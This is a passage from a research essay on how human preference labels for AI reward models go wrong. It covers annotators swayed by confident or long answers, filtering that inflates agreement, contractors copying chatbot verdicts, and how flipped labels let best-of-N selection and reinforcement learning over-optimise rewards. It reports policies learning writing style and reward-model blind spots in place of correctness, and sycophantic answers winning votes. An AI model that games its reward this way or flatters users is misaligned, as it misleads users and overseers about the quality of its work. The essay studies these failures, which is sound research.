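Positive reactions are weak evidence of accuracy, because a developer who didn't notice a bug won't blame the reviewer for missing it. Trębacz also lists over-reliance by developers among the new risks. If developers stop checking code that the model has approved, they won't catch the bugs it missed.

### What tests can settle

Tests can show whether a program gives the right output for the inputs tested. Measurements can show which of two programs is faster on given inputs, and an analyser can find known kinds of vulnerability. Developers' votes on these questions are a poor substitute for such tools where they are available. The tools aren't always available, because some programs are incomplete or need particular hardware or software versions to run.

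Tests also depend on the people or models that write them. In one CodePrefBench pair, the developers couldn't tell which program was correct because they didn't consider an input of zero. If a test writer had also forgotten about zero, both programs would have passed the tests.

A program that fails its tests may still be useful. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed 49 programmers code from early models alongside a correct solution. The programmers rated 42% of the failing programs as at least somewhat useful, along with all but two of the 77 that passed. The 42% is probably higher than for typical code, because the researchers deliberately included many failing programs that closely resembled the correct solution. The ratings depended mostly on how much work a program would take to fix (a correlation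 of 0.94). One program for counting even and odd digits, for example, needed only a small change to handle negative numbers.

Whether a nearly correct program deserves a high reward depends on how people will use the system. Such a program is valuable to a programmer who will correct it, but not to someone who will run it without reading it. Annotators who don't know which use the system's developers have in mind may reasonably disagree.

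People still need to judge whether code is clear to its maintainers, whether a page looks good, and whether a program does what the user meant by a vague request. It is safer to run the tests first and ask annotators to compare only programs that pass, as with proofs that Lean has checked. Annotators can then spend their eight minutes on qualities that the tests can't measure.

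## Confident wrong answers: when manner outweighs correctness

Comments that made faulty code sound right misled the preference models that Liu and colleagues trained. An answer's manner may mislead people in the same way. Testing this requires answers that differ in tone and a more careful check of whether each answer is true. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes both.

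### Changing the tone of an answer

The researchers had models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions asked for technical language or for simple words. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, a second scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

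These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported too few errors under every instruction, especially in assertive answers. They reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers found in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They therefore judged the assertive answers more accurate than the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. Errors that misrepresented the user's request followed the same pattern.

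The researchers' percentages are based on about 60 answers per instruction. The gap between 24.6% and 12.5% is roughly 14 answers out of 57 against 6 out of 48, which could be due to chance. The gap between 24.6% and 2.2% is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

The crowdworkers' figures also depend on how the researchers combined the marks. Four people checked each answer and the researchers used the most common verdict, so an error that only one person noticed was not counted. Individual crowdworkers probably noticed more errors than the table shows.

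They also had little time. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took under three minutes.

Crowdworkers both trusted and liked assertive answers. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Tone may not have caused the higher scores, because good answers may simply seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. Some of the preference for assertive answers may therefore be a reasonable preference for answers that attempt the task.

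In the earlier experiment, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question as an attention check. Crowdworkers rated it below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though changing the question doesn't change whether a statement is true. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and let it influence how they judge the details.

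None of these tasks involved a derivation. An annotator has to look up a fact but can check an algebraic step on the page, so tone may matter less in easy mathematics. But when annotators can't follow the argument, they have little to judge it by except how it is written.

### Persuasive answers to common misconceptions

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested false answers that a model had written to be persuasive. They collected 266 misconceptions, including some from mathematics. One is that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, although √2 × √2 = 2. Another is that every non-constant polynomial has a real root, which is false for x² + 1.

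In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One answer corrects the user and explains why. The other argues for the misconception. To make it convincing, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared the two answers for each misconception, giving 1,330 judgements. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Crowdworkers tended to prefer the true answer, but less reliably at the harder levels. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but at the hardest level it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

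When the correction was a single line, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model preferred the persuasive falsehood 95% of the time. This is less bad than it looks, because an objection without a reason is a poor answer even when it is correct. But it means a true answer may need a good explanation for the reward model to prefer it.

The 45% may be somewhat inflated, because sorting by Claude 2's estimates pushes claims that are true or debatable towards the hardest level. That level includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is hard to call simply false. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions they used may be true.

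The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the false answers had to persuade them without flattering them. Sharma and colleagues studied flattery in 15,000 pairs of chat answers from Anthropic's preference data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

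*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the problem in Anthropic's data and two other collections, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid, and suggests that it is narrower than it first appeared. Preferred answers validated users somewhat more on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Separating style from content in public votes

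Chatbot Arena, a public website, provides far more comparisons than these experiments. It works like BigCodeArena, but users can ask any question. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, but it assigns one strength to each model instead of a score to each answer.

In August 2024 the site's researchers tried to estimate how much of the ranking was due to length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added style to the formula:

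P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β is a model's strength, each z compares one feature of the two answers, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while comparing 40 tokens with 20 gives 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but readers would notice only the second difference.

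A statistical fit then finds the model strengths and style effects that together best predict the votes. It can separate the two because the same model writes longer answers in some comparisons than in others. The fit attributes a model's wins to length if they come mainly when its answer is longer, but raises its strength if it wins regardless of length. The adjusted ranking estimates what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

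The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. Its published coefficient was 0.249, so if two equally strong models each gave an answer, the one a standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. The adjusted ranking became the site's default view in May 2025.

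People still choose longer answers. For *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the results online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth with voters. NVIDIA's own assistant, trained from the same base model, scored 1,182 rating points against 1,161 for the best of the ten, but after the researchers adjusted for style, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

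The feature that attracts votes is harder to identify. In the first round, with 795 votes, lists and bold text had clear effects and length did not. In a second round, with 1,096 votes, the effect of bold text disappeared and that of length was the largest. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a small sample can't reliably separate their effects.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent study, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. One standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning after adjustment for other formatting alone, and 11% higher odds after adjustment for length and language as well. The lower figure would turn an even contest into a win rate of about 53%. Small advantages like this add up across a ranking, and the full adjustment moved 36 of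 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### Human votes and correct answers

These rankings don't show how often voters chose a wrong answer, because most of the questions have no answer key. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared votes with correctness indirectly, by testing the same reward models against both.

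The first test measured how often the reward model agreed with the voter on 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The second used questions with checkable answers. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from one model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. They also tested a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Guessing would score 50% in every column below. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MBPP-Plus is a set of short programming tasks.

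| Reward model | All votes | Votes on maths prompts | Correct on MATH | Correct on GPQA | Correct on MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 68.6% | 79% | 59% | 68% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 61.5% | 73% | 55% | 44% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61.6% | 65% | 57% | 49% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 59.0% | 68% | 55% | 74% |
| Longer answer wins | 59.8% | 57.5% | 50% | 48% | 31% |

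The length rule predicted votes slightly better than Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and did better than chance on mathematics prompts. But it was useless for finding the correct answer in MATH or GPQA, and in programming the shorter answer was usually correct. The OffsetBias reward model predicted votes less well than the length rule, but was the best in the table at choosing working programs.

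The comparison doesn't prove that voters picked wrong answers. Voters usually compared answers from two different models, and the stronger model may also write more, whereas both answers in a correctness pair came from the same model. The science column is also weaker evidence because GPQA is multiple choice, so an answer can be correct by luck.

Frick and colleagues then tested which measure better predicts the result of training. They used each of nine reward models, including the first four in the table, to choose training examples for a separate copy of the same small language model. They put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. They conclude that a reward model's accuracy at predicting human votes predicted its copy's rating better than its accuracy at picking correct answers.

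In the published scores, accuracy on votes isn't clearly a better predictor of the policy's final rating than accuracy on correctness tests. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on all votes correlates with that rating at about 0.71, compared with about 0.60 for average accuracy on the five correctness tests and about 0.75 for accuracy on MATH alone. With so few models, these differences could easily be due to chance.

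The final ratings also come from votes, so a policy that had learned to write longer, more confident answers without solving more problems could still have been rated highly. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the measures based on votes became slightly worse predictors, while the correctness measures predicted as well as before. Accuracy on votes is a sensible measure for a developer who wants a popular assistant, but the experiment can't show that using it produces better mathematics.

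### When manner is a good sign

Good presentation is part of what makes an answer good. In the dice example, solution B is longer than solution A because it explains why the method works, and many readers would rightly prefer it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn of a similar problem with their own adjustment. Writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so removing the effect of length may also remove some of the effect of quality.

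The French votes support this objection. If voters' taste for formatting were only a bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to models' measured abilities. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the figures were 0.70, 0.66 and 0.53, based on only 13 models. Adjusting for formatting didn't decisively change any of the correlations, and there was no sign that it improved them. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

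Answers can be too short, as one assistant in *RSI Arena* shows. Its median answer in the first round was 61 tokens, which leaves little room for a worked solution. After its agent studied the votes and retrained it, the median rose to 508 tokens, and it went from 207 rating points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind, even with style adjustment. The adjustment may have missed some of the effect of length, but the longer answers were probably also more useful.

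The evidence that confidence tracks correctness is weaker. In Hosking and colleagues' careful checks, complex answers contained somewhat fewer factual errors than simple ones, but assertive answers contained more than cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the hidden instructions set the tone regardless of how likely the model was to be right. Confidence could still be informative if a model wrote confidently only when its answer was likely to be correct, though training on votes that favour assertive answers would tend to weaken that link.

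The evidence that careful checking helps is clearer. The researchers found factual errors in the assertive answers at about 11 times the rate that the crowdworkers did. Even the small step of checking an answer for specific errors before scoring its overall quality made people's scores follow the errors somewhat more closely.

A better rating form can't make up for evaluators' lack of time or knowledge. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Giving accuracy and other qualities separate scores significantly improved evaluations by language models, but not those by crowdworkers.

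More engaged users may be less swayed by formatting. On Compar:IA, the advantage of bold text was 15.8% in conversations with one question and 3.1% in longer ones, while the advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Attention alone doesn't remove the preference for length. The voters in *RSI Arena* passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic, and some were attending a research conference on language models. Experience doesn't guarantee a careful check either. In CodePrefBench, three developers all chose the program that let an attacker delete files. Experts are most useful when they have time to work through the argument and know enough to test it.

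### How annotators agree on a wrong answer

The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. People can agree this well or better while missing nearly all the errors. Suppose 25 of 100 answers contain an error, and each annotator notices one error in ten and never flags a sound answer. Two annotators will both approve the 75 sound answers and about 20 of the flawed ones, so they will agree on more than 95 of the 100 answers.

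In that example, the annotators err independently and agree because errors are hard to notice. A confident manner is a second cause of agreement, because it pushes different people towards the same wrong choice. Suppose a fluent wrong solution is paired with a hesitant correct one, and each annotator picks the fluent one 84% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on 73% of such pairs. This is the second solution of the agreement equation, in which annotators are usually wrong, and it is implausible for a whole dataset but quite possible for pairs like these.

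Adding annotators makes such labels worse. With three annotators instead of one, the majority would choose the wrong solution in 93% of these pairs. The reward model would then learn from labels that look more reliable because more people checked them.

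## Large preference datasets: specialists, filtering and justifications

Developers usually clean a large preference dataset by asking several people to compare each pair of answers and keeping the judgements that match. But when a fluent wrong solution misleads most readers, asking more of them makes the label more likely to be wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA cleaned a public dataset of general requests this way, and reports agreement before and after the cleaning.

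### How NVIDIA filtered out disagreement

Three to five annotators, hired through the contractor Scale AI, judged each pair independently. They first rated both answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3). The scale has no zero, because the researchers wanted to discourage annotators from sitting on the fence, though annotators could declare that neither answer was valid. The researchers then cleaned the verdicts:

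1. They kept the three verdicts on each pair that were closest to one another.
2. They discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs.
3. They averaged the three, rounded to a whole number and discarded the pair if the result was zero, which removed 22% of the rest.

Filtering kept 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the total. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw verdicts, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third.

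Most of that rise comes from the procedure itself. If three annotators picked among the six verdicts by rolling a die, the second step would discard about 72% of their pairs, and the weighted kappa for the remainder would be about 0.8. The raw 0.489 shows that NVIDIA's annotators weren't guessing, but a kappa in the 0.8s after this kind of filtering is almost no evidence that the labels are good.

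With five annotators, the second step can't remove anything, because at least three must favour the same answer and any three verdicts on the same side of the scale lie within two points of each other. A three-to-two split can therefore appear unanimous in the dataset.

Suppose five annotators compare the short correct solution to the dice problem (A) with the fluent wrong one (C). Two notice that C counts the double six twice and mark A "much better", or −3. The other three miss the error and mark C "better", or +2. The procedure drops the two −3s as outliers, keeps the three +2s, and records a solid preference for C. With only three annotators, two of whom missed the error, the scores would have been −3, +2 and +2. These span five points, so the pair would have been discarded, and the reward model still would not have learned that C is wrong.

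### What the discarded pairs contained

In a later paper, the NVIDIA researchers say that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Discarding the pair is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it would be better to send it to an expert, as some of the smaller mathematics projects did. Expert review costs more, and the disagreement doesn't show which case applies.

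Discarding the pairs with an average of zero does less harm. Under these rules, a pair can average zero only when annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions, so many of these pairs were probably real ties. But they also include pairs in which one answer was only slightly better. A policy's answers to the same question are often similar in quality, and a reward model trained only on clear differences learns little about how to tell them apart.

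Some evidence suggests that careful collection produces better reward models overall. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B models trained on any of three earlier human-labelled datasets scored at most 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's earlier ratings of the same answers, scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from filtering.

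### Specialists for science and code

For their next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators with relevant backgrounds from 77 countries and regions. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models, and they had to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. The last column below shows how many of these justifications contained a word such as "accurate" or "wrong".

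| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators | Weighted kappa after filtering | Justifications that mention correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | 0.896 | 49.4% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 | 62.4% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 | 55.1% |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency | 0.857 | 41.9% |

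Wang and colleagues attribute the high kappas to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. The filtering could account for most of it. It was much the same as before, so specialists and generalists would have similar kappas even if science had been much harder to judge. The share of pairs removed from each part of the dataset would be more informative than the kappas.

This time the researchers also removed a pair if even one annotator marked both answers invalid, a label the guidelines reserved for cases where both were very poor. The filter was therefore especially likely to remove hard technical questions that neither model answered well.

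A more direct test is whether a reward model trained on the specialists' labels can recognise correct code. Two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, contain pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The reward model trained only on the code labels chose the right program 65.5% of the time on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench. The one trained only on the science labels judged code better, scoring 68.5% and 66.7%. The JudgeBench gap amounts to only five pairs, because the published scores imply that the benchmark has just 42 coding pairs.

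Wang and colleagues suggest that the code labels did poorly because both benchmarks measure only correctness, while the guidelines also told annotators to consider comments and coding style. Another result supports this, from RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of its answers across chat, mathematics, code and safety. The reward model trained on code labels ranked the better answer higher 94.0% of the time when that answer was also longer or more heavily formatted, but only 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, when the worse answer was. Although experienced engineers had produced the labels, with a kappa of 0.897, the reward model still couldn't separate the quality of an answer from its length and formatting.

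The coding instructions can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model trained on the general, science and code labels together had a similar weakness. It scored a concise good answer above a concise bad one 84.6% of the time, but above a long bad one only 59.8% of the time. Yet under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on a ranking, and annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer in a tie. For the reward model trained on the multilingual labels, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Its annotators had no special technical qualifications, so expertise doesn't explain the smaller drop.

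### Using human labels to guide model labels

Language models can label far more than 40,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. People verified only a small part of the data, called gold, while language models labelled a larger part, called silver.

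Annotators produced the gold labels by following guidance written for each pair. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and for code they had to instruct a language model to run the program. They could also consult language models on other tasks, but had to make the decision themselves. Liu and colleagues still call this human annotation, although NVIDIA would have forbidden the help from language models. For code, the Skywork rule seems better, since developers who only read programs often miss bugs.

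The researchers then repeated three steps over eight rounds:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. They retrieved fewer when it was right, down to one if it was 90% confident.
3. They had several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and combined the verdicts.

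This produced about a million pairs. The main reward model never trained directly on the gold labels, but those labels determined which of its judgements counted as mistakes and which examples the labelling models were given. One false gold label can therefore cause several more errors. If an annotator approves a fluent but invalid derivation, a reward model that correctly rejects it is marked wrong. The pipeline then fetches up to eight similar derivations and may give the labelling models the false label as an example to follow.

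The second stage checked tens of millions of public preference labels without human annotators. The researchers compared the labels with the outputs of their best reward model and another trained only on the human-verified data. They kept a pair without further checks when the best reward model's confidence in the existing label was high enough. This finds careless labels, but a pair still passes if its label and the reward model both favor the longer answer because of its length.

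The resulting reward models were much better than their predecessors. On the tests by Frick and colleagues described earlier, Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted human votes 62.2% of the time and picked correct answers 62.5% of the time. A new one of the same size scored 70.6% and 75.1%. The larger gain on correctness is encouraging because a reward model that had only learned voters' tastes would be expected to improve mainly at predicting votes. But the new model was also built on a newer base model, Qwen3, which may explain some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues report that, in separate experiments that varied the data and the labelling method, both careful curation and scale contributed to the gains.

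### Discussion until annotators agree

With a small enough dataset, researchers can ask annotators to resolve their disagreements instead of discarding the disputed cases. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepResearch RewardBench* for long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. Three annotators with doctoral-level training ranked the reports on each question independently, then discussed any differences. Agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages.

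How to interpret the 63% depends on whether it counts agreement among three people or between two. If people chose between two reports at random, all three would agree 25% of the time, while a given pair would agree 50% of the time. The researchers also made the task difficult on purpose by selecting reports of similar length with fairly close scores.

Discussion can lead people to the right answer when one of them has an argument that the others can check, such as a list of all 36 outcomes in the dice example. But people also give in because they are outnumbered, tired or less sure of themselves, and this raises agreement just as much. Either could explain the rise from 63% to 85%, as well as the rise from 73% to about 95% among the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries.

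A better test would have two separate panels discuss the same reports. If discussion uncovers real faults, the panels' verdicts should match more often than individuals' first rankings did. If it mostly produces consensus, the members of each panel would agree, but the two panels would often reach different verdicts. It would also help to record how often a lone dissenter persuaded the others, since a discussion that always ends with the original majority's view gives the same result as a vote.

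The way this project produced its rankings is a further reason to doubt that consensus means truth. The rankings started as scores that two AI judges gave using detailed rubrics, and the researchers removed cases where people completely disagreed with the AI's ranking. Liu and colleagues discuss the risk of circularity, noting that neither of the main AI judges was among the models they tested and that people checked every label. However, this checking could remove the AI judges' clearest mistakes without revealing the right ranking.

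One pair of reports shows how much can depend on the rubric. Both addressed whether small language models learn more from reinforcement learning or from imitating larger models. The preferred report earned 10 of 18 points, largely because it explained why imitation works better, as the rubric required. It cited little besides one older model and a blog. The other report earned 6 points, although it cited 32 different references and reported experimental results. Three AI judges without the rubric all preferred the second report, and the paper counts this as their error, but many experts might agree with the judges. The researchers examined 52 wrong judgements by hand and attributed 63.5% of them to judges using criteria that differed from the rubric's.

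### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Written justifications offer a way to check an annotator's reasons as well as the verdict. The first attempt to train on them, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, was discouraging. The researchers trained one model to write out an annotator's justification before giving its verdict, and another to give only the verdict. On a general benchmark, the model that wrote justifications was right 88.1% of the time and the verdict-only model 90.0%. The gap was wider on the mathematics and code questions, where they scored 84.9% and 90.9%. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 general tasks and that annotators had written the justifications in free form.

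A reward model can also choose the right answer by accident. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that list their reasons before choosing an answer. They used GPT-5 to split the human justifications in HelpSteer3 into separate points, then had another model count how many of those points appeared in each tested model's reasons. A broad reason could match only one human point, so vague criticism earned little credit.

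In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the second didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose the second answer and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose it but found none of them. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. Across the whole test, the two models matched human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. The best of the 19 models found only about 40% of them.

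These figures measure similarity to the annotators' reasons, which nobody had verified. A model gets no credit for noticing a real bug that the annotators missed. So a low score can mean that the model judged superficially, as o3-mini did here, or that it made a different but valid criticism.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded models during training for finding the human reasons:

reward = (match with the human reasons) × (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0)

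The first factor is higher when the matching reasons come early in the model's list. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the model gives three, of which the first and third match. The share of the model's reasons that match is 1/1 up to the first and 2/3 up to the third. Adding these shares and dividing by the annotators' four reasons gives 0.42. If the first and second had matched instead, the result would be 0.50.

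A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, against 75.7% for the same model rewarded only for its verdict. Its coding score was 95.2%, against 76.2%, but this is again a small number of pairs (40 correct out of 42, against 32). Its mathematics score was the same under both methods, though a smaller model's was 91.1%, against 78.6%.

The effect on the models' reasons was more striking. When the researchers rewarded only verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it was close to zero. This suggests that training on preference labels alone can teach a model to pick a winner first and justify it afterwards.

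The two NVIDIA and Qwen results are compatible. Imitating a justification means reproducing one annotator's wording, while the newer method lets the model reason in its own words and rewards it for reaching the same points. But justifications can't correct for a false label, because of the second factor in the formula. If the annotators preferred solution C in the dice problem, a model that explains the double counting and chooses A gets a reward of zero.

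### Who makes the labels

All of this assumes that the annotators did the work themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who rate or review material for OpenAI, on projects that in some cases have more than ten thousand contractors. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. According to one, it happens "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

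The accounts are anonymous and don't show what share of labels came from AI. AI use is also hard to detect. Internal instructions prohibit AI detectors as unreliable, so reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. A written justification gives them text to inspect, but a bare preference is a single click, so the only possible evidence of AI use is how long it took.

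A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. On easy pairs, asking several annotators is a good defence, because these choices will usually be outliers. If 10% of annotators choose at random between two answers, only about 5% of individual labels will be wrong as a result, and the errors will have no common pattern.

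Copied AI verdicts are harder to filter out because they tend to agree with each other. Suppose three of five annotators ask the same chatbot which solution is better and copy its verdict, while the other two work through the solutions and reach the opposite conclusion. NVIDIA's procedure would keep the three copied verdicts and drop the two human ones as outliers. If the three annotators also copied the chatbot's explanation, a reward model trained on justifications would learn the chatbot's reasons as if they were human ones.

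## Flipped labels: how annotation error reaches the reward model and the policy

A false label changes the scores that the reward model learns, and developers then train or select the policy on those scores. Random errors mostly slow this process down, but errors that favour one kind of answer can make the policy worse as developers optimise it harder.

### Random flips

Suppose a correct solution should score 2 points above a wrong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who make no slips prefer it with probability P = σ(2) = 0.881. Now suppose annotators record the opposite of their judgement at a rate ε, whatever the solutions look like. The correct solution gets the label if an annotator preferred it and recorded this properly, or preferred the other and slipped:

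observed probability = P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

With ε = 0.2 this comes to 0.729. A reward model that fits the labels then learns a gap of ln(0.729/0.271), or 0.99. That is half the true gap, but the correct solution still scores higher. Subtracting ½ from both sides shows why:

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

The order survives as long as ε is below ½. Flips compress large gaps the most, because the observed probability can never exceed 1 − ε:

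| True gap | Probability without flips | Probability with 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.573 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.729 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 1.32 |

Collecting more labels solves most of the problem. If 20% of labels are flipped, it takes roughly three times as many to order two similar solutions as reliably as with no flips, and about five times as many for two solutions with a true gap of 2. This assumes that the reward model learns the average verdict on similar pairs. But Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that a large network can also memorise individual labels, including false ones.

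### Flips that follow a pattern

Now suppose the wrong solution is fluent and confident, the kind that misled crowdworkers in the experiments on tone, and that this raises the flip rate for such pairs to 0.6. The same formula gives

(1 − 1.2) × 0.881 + 0.6 = 0.424

The learned gap is −0.31, so the reward model scores the wrong solution higher. Collecting more labels doesn't help, just as adding annotators didn't, because both only reinforce the wrong order.

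An average error rate can hide a group of pairs that annotators mostly mislabel. If annotators flip 60% of labels on a tenth of the pairs and 5% on the rest, the overall rate is 10.5%. That is about half the 20% in the first example, but the reward model learns the wrong order for one pair in ten.

### What selection does to a small blind spot

Best-of-N selection shows how a policy can exploit such errors. Suppose 50% of a policy's answers are right, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong in a way that the reward model scores highest of all. It scores right answers above plainly wrong ones. Selection then yields a right answer if none of the N samples is of the overrated kind and at least one is right, which has probability

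0.95^N − 0.45^N

For comparison, a hypothetical second reward model has no blind spot but a lot of random error. Its scores for right answers and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the average for right answers is one standard deviation higher.

| Samples (N) | Blind spot: right answer chosen | Blind spot: overrated wrong answer chosen | Random error: right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
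| 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 19% | 74% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% | 86% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 92% |

With the blind spot, selection improves the chosen answers up to four samples and then makes them worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an overrated answer. Their average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the scores sees steady progress. Researchers call this pattern of rising scores and falling quality reward over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning can produce it too, by making the overrated kind of answer more common.

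Frick and colleagues let real reward models choose among up to 32 programs for each of the short programming tasks in MBPP-Plus. Many of the models chose worse programs as the number of samples grew. They note that sampling 32 answers shifts a policy's output about as much as the usual reinforcement learning methods do.

Reward models for reasoning steps have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to reward whole solutions, and the policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. In another, rewording a policy's solutions removed 43% of its gain in reward from a process reward model, which means that much of what the policy had learned was writing style.

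### Why accuracy predicts so little

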